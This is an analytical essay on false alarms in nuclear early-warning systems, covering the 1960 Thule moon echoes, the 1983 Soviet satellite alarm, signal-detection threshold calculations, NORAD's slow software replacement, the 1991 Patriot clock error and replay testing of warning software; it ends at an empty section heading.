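Senators Hart and Goldwater were right that nobody came close to launching a nuclear attack. But this fault was easy to recognise because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. The November 1979 scenario had been much more convincing. The senators also noticed "an air of confusion" after the staff had dismissed the data, and they asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray signals. Brown's assurance to Carter that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause, went well beyond this evidence.

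Sagan's criticism is strongest on the period between the two June alerts, when NORAD relied on a patch it could barely test and left suspect equipment connected to the bomber force. These were organisational decisions that a better chip would not have improved. GAO (1985) blamed the false warnings of these years on lax test procedures as well as the chip.

His claim that officials were reluctant to learn is less convincing. The Pentagon acknowledged "faulty message design" as well as the failed chip, and NORAD changed the design. In January 1981 the Air Force also opened a System Integration Office responsible for the technical integrity of the entire warning system. Hart and Goldwater had been disturbed to find that four Air Force commands shared management of the system, although they found no evidence that this had contributed to the June alerts.

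## Changing a detection threshold as an engineering or a policy decision

The false alerts of November 1979 and June 1980 came from NORAD's computers and communications equipment while the sensors were working correctly. Other false alarms have started with the sensors, when a radar or satellite picked up something real and the detection logic mistook it for a missile. Engineers can respond by raising the detection threshold, filtering out the source or adding another sensor. Any of these changes may also affect which real launches the system reports, so it matters who approves them.

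### Moon echoes at Thule

The radar site at Thule in Greenland, the first in the BMEWS network, reached its initial operational capability on 1 October 1960. Four days later it set off a level-five alarm, then the highest level, in NORAD's operations centre. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray's official Air Defense Command study, attributes the alarm to the rising moon. Thule's search radars projected two fans of energy, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. The moon entered the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer never predicted where any missile would land.

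A radar pulse takes about two seconds to travel to the moon and back, according to *BMEWS*, McManus's (1996) memoir of his time as a radar technician at Thule. An echo from a missile at the search radar's full range of 2,500 nautical miles returns in about three hundredths of a second. Radars calculate distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo, so a late echo of an old pulse can look like a prompt echo of a new one. That is probably why the moon looked like something much closer.

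To solve the problem, engineers at RCA, the contractor that built and ran the site, designed a "Moon Gater" that shifted the receivers' frequency every second and a half. The moon's echo took so long to return that the receivers had moved to another frequency by the time it arrived. Staff turned the device on when they expected the moon to rise in one of the radar's sectors. Scripps News also describes a repair based on changing frequencies, and Ray confirms that a permanent fix kept moon echoes out of the computer.

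McManus recalls that the fix left the receivers slightly out of tune, and that indicator lights in the monitoring room routinely turned from green to yellow, which meant "marginal". He does not say whether the radar could miss a weak missile echo in that state. Anyone approving the change would have needed to know this, especially since an attacker could look up the times of moonrise.

It is less certain how alarmed people were. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" and bombers poised on runways, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* notes that some accounts are much calmer than others. McManus writes that the doors of Cheyenne Mountain stayed shut for hours, but NORAD's operations centre was still in a building at Ent Air Force Base at the time. He probably arrived at Thule after the alarm, because he worked on tracking radars and Thule had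 none until 1961. His account of the equipment is more reliable, and he agrees with Ray that the data did not fit a real attack.

The lack of a tracking radar may have contributed to the false alarm. The original plan included three trackers at Thule, partly to reduce false alarms. The Air Force left them out of the first phase to stay within a budget ceiling of $822.7 million, and construction of a single tracker began only in October 1960. Ray does not claim that a tracker would have recognised the moon, but the officials who set the ceiling had removed a safeguard against false alarms without changing a detection threshold.

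Electrical interference from signal generators used in maintenance and from vehicles near the antennas soon caused false alarms too, so the staff moved the generators into screened rooms and fitted suppressors to the vehicles. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms until engineers installed a filter in July 1961. Raising the threshold would have been a poor substitute for these repairs, because a level high enough to exclude the moon's strong echo could also have excluded missiles.

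### Reflected sunlight in September 1983

The Soviet Union put its satellite warning system, Oko, into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the control centre south of Moscow, judged the alarm false. He expected a real American attack to be massive.

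Soviet ground radars showed no missiles either, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on failures of automated systems. At first this was only weak evidence of a false alarm, because the radars would also have shown nothing early in a real attack. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimate that the satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, which leaves a gap of about 15 minutes.

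In *Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not cope with reflections of the sun. Forden and his co-authors reconstructed the geometry and found that the satellite Cosmos 1382, the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in line when the alarm sounded. The satellite viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle, so the atmosphere normally absorbed much of the unwanted sunlight. But near the equinox, high clouds could act as mirrors, and because of their height the atmosphere would have absorbed far less of the reflected light.

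The cloud explanation is presented as a guess. Podvig worked on both papers, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first. Still, the geometry is strong evidence for reflected sunlight, whether or not clouds reflected it.

Oko's designers had considered that sunlight could cause missed detections. Podvig explains that they planned overlapping coverage partly so that sunlight, direct or reflected from clouds, would not blind every satellite in a position to detect a launch. In September 1983, reflected sunlight instead caused the system to report launches that had not happened.

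Programmers then rewrote the software to filter out such reflections, according to the AI Incident Database. Forden and colleagues also mention later hardware and software changes for this purpose. Neither source describes the new logic, so it is unclear whether the engineers moved a threshold or added a separate test for reflections.

From 1984 the Soviet Union also kept a satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, which let the system view the missile fields from a second direction. Forden and colleagues treat this as consistent with their explanation of the alarm, but it may not have been a response to the alarm. The first of these satellites went up only six months after the alarm, and Podvig gives another good reason for it, which is that a geostationary satellite could cover the gaps when the older satellites failed, as they often did.

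### Deriving the optimal threshold

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that grew partly out of radar research, gives the threshold that minimizes the expected loss from errors. Suppose a sensor gives each event a reading, x. Before anyone sees the reading, the probability that the event is an attack is p. The probability density of x is f₁(x) if the event is an attack and f₀(x) if it is harmless. M is the extra loss from missing an attack compared with reporting it, and F is the extra loss from a false alarm compared with correctly reporting nothing.

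If the system does not report the event, the expected cost of a possible miss is proportional to p × f₁(x) × M. If it does, the expected cost of a possible false alarm is proportional to (1 − p) × f₀(x) × F. Reporting is therefore the better choice when

```
p × f₁(x) × M  >  (1 − p) × f₀(x) × F
```

Dividing both sides by p × f₀(x) × M gives the usual form of the rule:

```
f₁(x) / f₀(x)  >  (1 − p) / p  ×  F / M
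```

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the reading is in an attack than in a harmless event. The right side multiplies the odds against an attack, (1 − p) / p, by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss, F / M. The system should report a detection when the likelihood ratio exceeds this product.

Only the left side describes the sensor. Engineers can estimate f₀ from years of harmless events and, less well, f₁ from test launches. But p depends on what other governments intend to do, and F and M depend on how a country's own forces respond to warning. If bombers need several minutes to escape, a miss does more harm. If their crews start engines at the first indication of an attack, a false alarm does more harm too. Two countries with the same satellite could therefore have good reason to set different thresholds.

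### Moving the threshold by half a standard deviation

Suppose readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for harmless events and 4 for attacks. The likelihood ratio at a reading x is then e^(4x − 8). The table compares two thresholds.

| Threshold | False alarms per 1,000 harmless events | Attacks missed | Likelihood ratio at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
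| 3 | 1.35 | 16% | 55 |
| 2.5 | 6.2 | 7% | 7.4 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2.5 more than halves the misses and multiplies the false alarms by 4.6. The best threshold depends on the right side of the rule. It is 3 if the right side equals 55, and 2.5 if the right side equals 7.4. An engineer who makes this change is therefore acting as though attack had become about seven times as likely, or a miss about seven times as bad relative to a false alarm.

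If there are 10,000 harmless events for every attack, the threshold of 3 is right when a miss is about 180 times as bad as a false alarm, and 2.5 is right when it is about 1,350 times as bad. Measuring the sensor cannot settle which figure is correct. Few defence ministers could defend either figure, but every threshold implies one, even if nobody has written it down.

A crisis makes the threshold harder to choose. If the odds against an attack fall from 10,000 to 1 to 1,000 to 1, and the harm from a false alarm and from a miss stays the same, the optimal threshold drops from 3 to about 2.4. But leaders who expect an attack are more likely to believe a false alarm, so the harm from one may also rise. If it rises tenfold relative to the harm from a miss, the optimal threshold returns to 3. The alarm of September 1983 came during such a period, when the United States was planning to deploy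 new missiles in Europe and NATO was preparing an exercise that Soviet leaders feared might be cover for an invasion.

A lower threshold also makes each alarm less likely to be real. If there are 10,000 harmless events for every attack, about one alarm in 17 is real at a threshold of 3, and about one in 68 at 2.5. Duty officers who get used to so many false alarms may be slower to act on a real one.

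The accuracy of the calculation depends on its list of harmless events. Ray's summary of the 1957 requirement for BMEWS mentions false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but not from the moon. If the designers left the moon out of f₀, their estimate of the false alarm rate would have been wrong at any threshold. The other distribution is uncertain because nobody has ever recorded readings from a real nuclear missile attack.

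### The conference counts of 1979 and 1980

Hart and Goldwater's conference counts are the best public figures on the load that sensors placed on American command posts. Routine missile display conferences rose from 1,544 in 1979, about four a day, to 2,159 in the first half of 1980, about twelve a day. Their monthly rate rose by a factor of 2.8, while that of conferences on possible threats rose by a factor of 1.8.

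Hart and Goldwater attributed all the routine conferences either to physical phenomena that the sensors had actually detected or to reconfiguration of the sensors. They did not explain why the number of conferences rose so sharply. Possible reasons include more foreign test launches, more natural heat sources, more work on the sensors and a change in the rules for calling a conference.

A lower threshold could also have increased the number of routine conferences. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2.67 would multiply false alarms by 2.8. There is no evidence that anyone made such a change in 1980, but the published counts cannot rule it out because they omit the number of harmless events that the sensors detected and ignored, and the number of launches they missed. The routine conferences were also not all false alarms, since some presumably concerned real launches that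 threatened nobody.

The senators described the conferences that followed changes to a sensor as a way to evaluate the data. They did not suggest that the duty officers had any say in whether to make the changes.

### The argument for policy approval

The main argument for taking threshold changes to policy officials is that these changes alter how often forces go on alert. Under Strategic Air Command's orders in early June 1980, for example, a sensor that reported more false launches would have sent crews to their aircraft more often, even if nobody responsible for the bombers had changed anything.

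A threshold change can also alter how much time leaders have. Suppose a satellite scans the same area every ten seconds. Requiring three detections in a row instead of one would remove many false alarms but delay every real warning by twenty seconds. That is about one per cent of an intercontinental missile's flight. It would be a larger share of the flight of a missile from a nearby submarine, and the delay might matter to an aircraft crew that needs several minutes to escape.

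Commanders have set this balance before. According to the 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses, theatre commanders adopted the strategy of "assured" warning, which puts speed ahead of certainty. They therefore accepted that their own forces would have to take cover for more false reports.

It also matters which officials set the threshold. By 1980 a reorganisation had given Strategic Air Command the management and operation of the early warning sensors, while NORAD's commander kept responsibility for interpreting the data. Hart and Goldwater thought that deciding whether an attack was under way should stay separate from responding to it, though they admitted there had been little or no formal study of the question. The choice of threshold is a good reason to keep the two separate, because a command with bombers to save will tend to worry more about a miss than about a false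 alarm, and may choose a threshold that suits its own purposes but is bad for the country.

### The engineers' reply

Engineers can answer that sensors need constant adjustment because background noise keeps changing. The infrared system described in the 2011 instruction automatically calculated the weakest signal it could detect in a given area and updated that figure in real time. A board of senior officials could not meet every time the background changed, and a sensor might be badly set while engineers waited for the board's approval.

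The worked example supports them. Suppose that ageing electronics add 0.5 to every reading, so the two means become 0.5 and 4.5. If the threshold stays at 3, false alarms rise to 6.2 per 1,000 and misses fall to 7 per cent, as if someone had lowered the threshold to 2.5 on a healthy sensor. Raising it to 3.5 restores the original rates. A rule that froze the threshold would therefore have let the balance between false alarms and misses change without anyone's approval.

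But raising the threshold from 3 to 3.5 on a healthy sensor would increase misses from 16 to 31 per cent. The same adjustment can therefore be routine calibration or a new policy, depending on whether it changes the expected rates of false alarms and misses.

The engineers can also argue that later checks will catch the extra false alarms a lower threshold produces. Suppose a radar wrongly confirms one in every 1,000 harmless events, and its errors are independent of the satellite's. Lowering the satellite's threshold from 3 to 2.5 would then raise the false alarms that pass both sensors from 1.35 to 6.2 per million harmless events. The rate still rises 4.6 times, but from a very low level.

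The argument from later checks works only for decisions that wait for the radar. On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command sent crews to their aircraft shortly after the first false report, before the command posts had finished comparing data. The command's new instructions after the June alerts made the argument much stronger. Sensor engineers could not have issued those instructions, and a command could weaken the argument again by changing its orders.

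Later checks are also much less useful when engineers raise a threshold. Radar can show that a satellite report is false, but it cannot recover the warning time lost when a satellite misses a real launch. In the American system of 1980, the radars could raise an alarm without the satellites, so a launch the satellites missed might still have been detected, but with less warning.

A threshold that is too high is also harder to notice than one that is too low. Duty officers see the extra false alarms from a low threshold within weeks, but with a high one they are interrupted less and may think the system has improved. In the worked example, engineers would need around sixty observed launches to be reasonably confident that the miss rate had risen from 7 to 16 per cent. Engineers who hear about every false alarm but very few misses could easily raise a threshold too far while trying to improve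 the system.

The engineers are therefore right about calibration, and the case for policy approval is strongest for changes to the balance between false alarms and misses. To accommodate both, officials could approve limits on false alarms, misses and reporting time, and engineers could adjust the threshold freely within them. In the worked example, limits of 7 false alarms per 1,000 harmless events and 10 per cent of attacks missed would allow any threshold between about 2.46 and 2.72. Going back to 3 would need the officials' approval. The limit on misses is the weak point, because engineers would have to estimate the miss rate from test launches and simulations, and officials might trust the estimate too much.

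### Public rules on who may decide

There appears to be no public rule specifying which person or board may change the detection threshold of a strategic warning sensor. Ray does not record who approved the repairs at Thule. RCA's staff operated the site until January 1962, so the contractor's engineers were at least closely involved in deciding which echoes could reach the warning computer.

The 2011 instruction makes a Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office responsible for controlling the system's architecture and operating procedures, but the relevant passage does not mention thresholds. Officials and engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a threshold is part of the architecture or a maintenance setting. Other instructions, which govern the review and configuration boards, may settle the question.

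The instruction also sets out a related choice in theatre warning, which is how many actions an operator must take to release a missile report. In peacetime the operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, which reduces the risk of sending a report by accident. In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow release with a single action. Headquarters decided in advance that speed could justify more accidental reports, and it left the site commander to decide when. The instruction requires no further approval for the change, even though a false report could do the most harm at such a time.

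## Slow software change from 1981 to 1991

After officials approve a change, programmers still have to build it into the system's software. At NORAD in the mid-1980s this often took a year and a half to two years. In 1981 the Air Force began a programme to replace the computers, and ten years later the programme was still years from completion.

### Four functions on one processor

NORAD's 427M system ran missile warning, air defence, support for the battle staff and control of the system itself as linked programs on the same processor. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) quotes a 1982 Air Force study that said this arrangement made the system harder to operate, maintain and modify.

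Programs that share a processor also share its time and memory. Suppose programmers add a step to the air defence program so that it can follow more aircraft. Nobody notices the change until a busy day, when the extra step uses time that the missile warning program needs and warnings come out late. If the programmers also rearrange a table that both programs read, the missile warning program may read the wrong number. A change to air defence therefore calls for regression tests of the other three functions too.

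Conoley (1990), in *Cheyenne Mountain System Acquisitions*, traces the design of 427M to problems with the system before it. Conoley, an Air Force officer who had worked with NORAD's computers at various times since 1972, writes that the earlier system used eleven mainframes with many awkward interfaces between them. The planners of 427M cut the number to two, which also saved money. This was reasonable, but the difficult links were now between programs rather than machines.

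The choice of computer slowed software changes further. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told NORAD to use standard Honeywell machines. Conoley describes these as business-oriented, but missile warning has to process data as it arrives. In 1981 GAO estimated that making the standard software do this cost nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of NORAD's software resources. NORAD had also postponed 49 missile warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity.

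### The estimate of 18 to 24 months

In its 1984 statement of need for Granite Sentry, a programme to replace part of 427M, the Air Force said that it took "18 to 24 months to implement many software changes", as quoted by GAO. The Air Force added that the links between functions unnecessarily increased the risk of each change.

The statement was a request for new computers, so there was a reason to emphasise the slow cases. Its estimate also applies to "many" changes, not all. NORAD had produced its June 1980 software patch in three days at most, although that patch failed. The passage that GAO quotes does not show how much of the time went to programming, testing or waiting for approval. The estimate is still believable because Air Force Space Command separately told the auditors that changes were becoming more expensive and took more labour than before.

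Known faults remained in the software while changes were pending. NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts processed warning data differently, so the same input could produce different assessments of an attack. The Air Force recognised this in 1980, but GAO testified in 1985 that about half the differences remained. In a 1986 report, GAO warned of "momentary confusion" about the size of an attack.

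These differences also made comparing the command posts a less reliable way to detect faults. In June 1980, duty officers recognised the false data partly because the posts were receiving different numbers. A disagreement is weaker evidence of a fault if the posts often disagree about real data. The planned replacement would give all four posts standard missile warning software, which should remove the confusion, but a mistake in that software could then produce the same wrong answer at all four.

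Old hardware made delay riskier. NOVA computers controlled communications between 427M's main processor and the warning displays. Their manufacturer had stopped supplying parts, so NORAD made some itself and took others from retired machines.

### The replacement programme

The Air Force began five separate projects to replace the computers and communications at Cheyenne Mountain. The table shows their expected completion dates and costs over time. Most of the figures come from GAO's *Attack Warning* (1994).

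| When estimated | Expected completion | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, in 1981 | 1987 | $968 million |
| 1986 | 1989–1992 | not given |
| 1989 | 1994 | at least $1.31 billion |
| 1990 | 1995 | $1.58 billion |
| 1991, by GAO | not given | over $1.9 billion |
| 1994 | December 1998 | over $1.86 billion |

In 1981, completion was expected to take six more years. GAO told Congress in 1985 that solutions "always seem to be a few years away", and in 1994 completion was still expected to take another four years.

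Divided management was one reason the software changed slowly. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) describes frequent turnover among managers and a habit of deferring problems. Five Air Force commands shared the work and settled disputes by consensus, through boards and working groups. GAO recommended a single manager with authority over the whole system. The Air Force did not appoint one, and its own review team blamed the process more than the management structure. GAO nevertheless lists the recommendation as implemented, because the Air Force had named an executive manager for the programme.

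Conoley, who for six months in 1986 supervised the managers of the project to replace the communications computers, recalls that nobody had a complete copy of the specifications. The contractor was bidding on an old version, and nobody could identify the user who had set the requirements.

Some of the apparent progress came from postponing work. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1991) reports that in August 1990 an Air Force council deferred 19 requirements from the second phase of Granite Sentry. Four of them had already been deferred from the first phase and now moved to the fourth phase. To avoid a possible one-year delay, the Air Force also accepted critical displays that took at least 15 seconds to switch between screens, although the specification allowed only two seconds.

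Conoley, who had led the Air Force Space Command office for Granite Sentry, presented the project as a model for later ones, though he admitted that his involvement might bias him. The first phase went into operation in February 1989, but the Air Force stopped the second in March 1990 after serious problems in testing, two months before the date on his study.

The new software was also hard to change. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1992) found that developers had tailored it to particular computers. When one project switched to a different manufacturer's machines, it could reuse only 155,000 of the 341,000 lines of code it needed. GAO attributed this to the lack of an overall design covering all five projects. The Air Force had separated the functions that 427M had tied together, but without such a design the new parts did not fit together well.

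### The Patriot clock error

GAO did not publicly blame any particular false alarm or missed launch on NORAD's slow software changes, so it is hard to judge how much danger the delays caused. The harm from delay is clearer in a Gulf War case. On 25 February 1991, a battery of Patriots, the US Army's mobile air defence missiles, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

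GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the system's clock. When a Patriot radar detected an object that resembled a Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next and searched only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time since the last detection.

The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary it is 0.0001100110011..., and the pattern never ends. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the program cut the number off:

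```
stored value    = 0.00011001100110011001100 in binary
                = 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)
error per tick  = 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ seconds
ticks in 100 h  = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
total error     = 3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds
```

A Scud travelling at 3,750 miles an hour, the speed GAO gives, covers about 575 metres in 0.3433 seconds. GAO puts the shift in the range gate at 687 metres, which implies a somewhat faster missile. Both distances are far greater than the shift of about 137 metres at which the system lost a Scud.

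Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) that the truncated number alone does not explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the clock error is almost the same at both pulses, subtracting one time from the other removes nearly all of it. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves two millimetres.

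According to Skeel, a computer scientist, the Army had added a more accurate conversion routine during its wartime changes to the software. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The program could therefore subtract an old, inaccurate time from a new, accurate one. The table shows the effect for two pulses one second apart, after 100 hours of running.

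| Conversion used | First pulse (seconds) | Second pulse (seconds) | Calculated interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old for both | 359,999.6567 | 360,000.6567 | 1.0000 |
| Old, then new | 359,999.6567 | 360,001.0000 | 1.3433 |
| New for both | 360,000.0000 | 360,001.0000 | 1.0000 |

GAO's investigators examined the code and did not mention a partial fix. Skeel attributes his account of one only to "further inquiries", but it is probably right, because a partial fix explains why the error did not cancel.

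If so, replacing only some of the old clock conversions was worse than replacing none. The Army still had good reason to modify the software, because it had designed the Patriot to intercept aircraft flying at up to Mach 2, and Scuds flew at about Mach 5.

A short regression test would probably have missed this fault. After one hour the two conversions differ by only 0.0034 seconds, which moves the range gate 7 metres. To find it, somebody would have had to check every place where the program converted the time, or run a test for most of a day. After the war the Army ran an endurance test to look for other problems caused by long running times.

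### The correction that arrived a day late

On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The office released corrected software on 16 February, but the software did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

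In the student paper *Deadly Round-Off Error*, Saǧlam (2016) adds that the software cassettes did not have the highest delivery priority, and that they left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day. If those dates are right, seven of the ten days passed before the cassettes left the country.

The crews could avoid the problem without new software by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not say how long was too long. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

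They could have worked out the limit from the Israeli data, because the shift grew in proportion to running time. A shift of 20 per cent after eight hours meant one of 50 per cent after 20 hours, enough for tracking to fail. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The message of 21 February could have included an order to restart every eight hours.

American commanders had also refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis used recorders and found the shift. Without that equipment, it was harder for the Army to discover that the Patriot needed a change.

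The delay probably led to deaths, though it is impossible to know how many. Even a correctly tracked Scud might have got through, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit them. Changing the software quickly was also risky. The Army modified it six times during the conflict, and according to Skeel, one of its modifications introduced the mismatch.

### Differences from strategic warning

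The delays at Dhahran and NORAD had different causes. The Army had a correction ready within five days but then had to deliver it to batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel. Faster transport might have saved soldiers at Dhahran. At NORAD, programmers had to untangle the main warning software before they could change it safely. Delivery explains little of the two-year wait there, because the software ran inside Cheyenne Mountain, a short distance from NORAD's test facility.

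A bad change to Patriot's software might waste interceptors on a missile that was not there, but one at NORAD could produce a false report that put nuclear bomber crews on alert. The Army could therefore reasonably accept more risk from a hasty correction. It also learned from every Scud that Iraq fired, while NORAD had no real attacks to learn from.

Dual phenomenology gives strategic warning more chances to catch an error, but software faults can undo the benefit of a second sensor. According to Saǧlam, another unit had tracked the Scud on its way to Dhahran and the battery's operators were expecting it, but their own radar searched in the wrong place. In 1994 GAO found that in certain circumstances two new subsystems at Cheyenne Mountain could wrongly treat reports from different sensors as duplicates and discard all but one.

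The Air Force was still running the old systems alongside the new ones because the new ones had not passed all their tests. Running both cost an extra $22 million a year. GAO counted this expense as a result of the programme's failures, but the arrangement also kept the old equipment available while engineers worked on the faults in the new. A Patriot battery had to shut down for at least an hour or two to install each software change.

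## Testing new software against recorded false alarms

When the Air Force ran its old and new systems side by side at Cheyenne Mountain, it could compare them only on what the sensors detected during those months. A new version can handle many ordinary months correctly and still report an attack because of a moonrise or reflected sunlight, as earlier systems did in 1960 and 1983. To check for such errors without waiting for similar conditions to recur, testers can run each new version on a replay library, which is a collection of recordings of past false alarms.

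### How a replay works

The recording should contain the raw sensor data. If the old software discarded weak signals and only its processed data were saved, testers can't check whether new software would mistake those signals for missiles. Testers also need the arrival time of each piece of data, because warning software compares reports that arrive within seconds of each other and may reach a different result if their order changes. Finally, they need a record of the system's state that day, including its thresholds, its reference data and any sensors out of service.

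Analysts then agree on the correct output, preferably before anyone runs the new version, because they may be tempted to accept a plausible answer once they have seen it. The testers run the old and new versions on the same recording and examine every difference, including apparent improvements. A false alarm may have disappeared because the new version recognises its cause, or because it no longer detects signals that faint.

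Even a single version of a program can give different results on the same recording. ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, is one of the few warning systems whose testers have published their procedure. Cochran, Kohler and colleagues (2018), in *Earthquake Early Warning ShakeAlert System*, explain that its programs process data from many stations at once, in an order that varies slightly from run to run. The estimates usually vary by less than 5 per cent, but sometimes the number of alerts changes. The testers therefore run four to eight copies in parallel and average the results. Averaging makes sense for an earthquake's magnitude, but if nuclear warning software raised a false alarm in one of eight runs, testers would need to explain it however good the average was.

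### Three cases for a library

Public accounts of three incidents are detailed enough to sketch a small library, although the raw recordings, if they survive, are not public.

On 3 October 1979, the night of Odom's 4 a.m. telephone call, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, used to detect submarine-launched missiles, picked up a rocket body in low orbit that was close to falling back to Earth. Hart and Goldwater report that the radar generated a false report of a launch and an impact. A descending rocket body can probably look much like a missile over the short stretch of sky that one radar covers.

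In this case, the software should report a piece of space debris and no launch. GAO describes a centre at NORAD that tracked every man-made satellite from launch to decay, so the rocket body was presumably on its list. Testers would need the list as it stood that night. A current list no longer includes the rocket body, so using it would make the test harder than the original problem, while a list corrected afterwards would make the test too easy. Testers should also add a simulated missile on a similar path, because otherwise a crude filter that ignored everything low and fast would pass.

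On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces launched four SS-N-6 submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. One of them seemed to be on course to land in the United States. While a missile's motor is burning, nobody can tell exactly where it will land, because that depends on when the motor stops. GAO calls the range of possible impact points a "threat fan". A fan calculated early in the flight can include places that the missile will never reach.

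The missiles in this case were real, so the software should report four launches, not "no alarm". Each launch should have a fan that narrows as data arrive, and the testers should check how soon the software rules out North America as a target. A new version that rules it out sooner may not be better, because it could also rule it out for a missile that was heading there.

Anyone building this test case would first have to determine which sensor produced the unusual fan. GAO's text attributes the March alert to the Mount Hebo radar, but its list links that radar to the October incident. The text is probably wrong, since Mount Hebo is about 6,000 kilometres from the Kurils.

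The third case began on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was larger than those that usually flew from there and climbed to more than 1,400 kilometres. Operators of a Russian early warning radar near Murmansk thought it resembled an American submarine-launched missile. A single missile could plausibly have preceded a larger attack, because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could have blinded the radars.

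Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but by most accounts the notice never reached the radar crew. The rocket fell near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable link to his commanders, for the first time. People disagree about how close this came to a real crisis.

The radar correctly detected a real rocket, so this case tests how quickly the software shows that the rocket is heading away from Russia. Testers should run the case with and without the Norwegian notice in the reference data. They should also simulate a missile that rises from the same waters during the notified period and turns towards Russia, to check that a notice of one launch does not cause the software to miss another.

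GAO thought that false indications of a launch could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions", whereas it considered the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable. Testing software against a library of recorded false alarms makes a repeat of a known exception less likely, but the library can't include exceptions that haven't happened yet. For example, a library compiled in September 1960 would not have included the radar echoes from the moon that caused a false alarm the next month.

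### What a clean result proves

Suppose a new version fails on a fraction p of the unusual events it will meet. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p, which appeared earlier in connection with the Test Control Flight, is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ       = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p)  = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
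p              ≈ 3/n
```

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The exact formula is better for very short runs.

| Clean independent cases | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A version that passed all three cases above could therefore still fail on more than half of all unusual events. Sixty recorded cases would be a good-sized library for a nuclear warning system, but a version that passed them all could still fail on one unusual event in twenty.

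Even these figures are too favourable for most real libraries, because the formula holds only if the cases are independent and are a random sample of future events. Sixty slightly altered copies of the March 1980 launches would not be independent, and a library contains only the events that somebody noticed and saved.

It takes longer to show that software meets a limit on false alarms per year. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of r a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−rT). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in ten years, testers need about 30 years without a false alarm, because that is when e^(−0.1T) falls to 5 per cent. If one false alarm occurs, they need about 47 years in total.

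No version of the software is likely to stay in service that long. Testers could replay 30 years of raw data in much less time, but only if someone had kept all of it and the sensors had hardly changed.

### ShakeAlert's test suite

ShakeAlert has tested its software this way for years. Its testers work independently of the developers. According to Cochran and colleagues, the 2018 test suite contained more than 120 events, including distant earthquakes that had caused false alerts, signals from sensor calibration, noisy or dead channels, and leap-second corrections. Candidate software also had to complete at least two weeks of shadow running, in which it processed live data on test servers set up like the real ones, without its output reaching users.

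*Shakealert Earthquake Early Warning* (Lux, Smith and McGuire, 2025) still describes the same procedure, with four to eight parallel replays and a minimum of two weeks on live data. Two weeks is enough to find crashes, memory problems and other faults that show up in normal running. But it provides almost no evidence about false alerts, because two weeks without one is compatible with a rate of up to 78 a year.

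In the evaluation by Cochran and colleagues, the software gave a timely matching alert for 28 of 40 main earthquakes, was too late for four and missed eight. The standard for a match was lenient, since the first estimate could be off by almost two units of magnitude or almost 100 kilometres. The developers were changing this early version quickly, so the results are more useful for understanding the test than for judging the present system.

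One of the summary scores also contained a hidden policy choice, because the number of earthquakes in the test determined how much a miss counted relative to a false alert. The score was the average across all the earthquakes, with a missed one counted as zero, minus one percentage point for each false alert. With 40 earthquakes and a typical score of 83 per cent, one miss lowers the average by about two points in a single run, so a miss counts about twice as much as a false alert. If the testers doubled the number of earthquakes by adding recordings, a miss would lower the average by only about one point, and the two errors would count about equally.

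### The flaw that the old recordings did not expose

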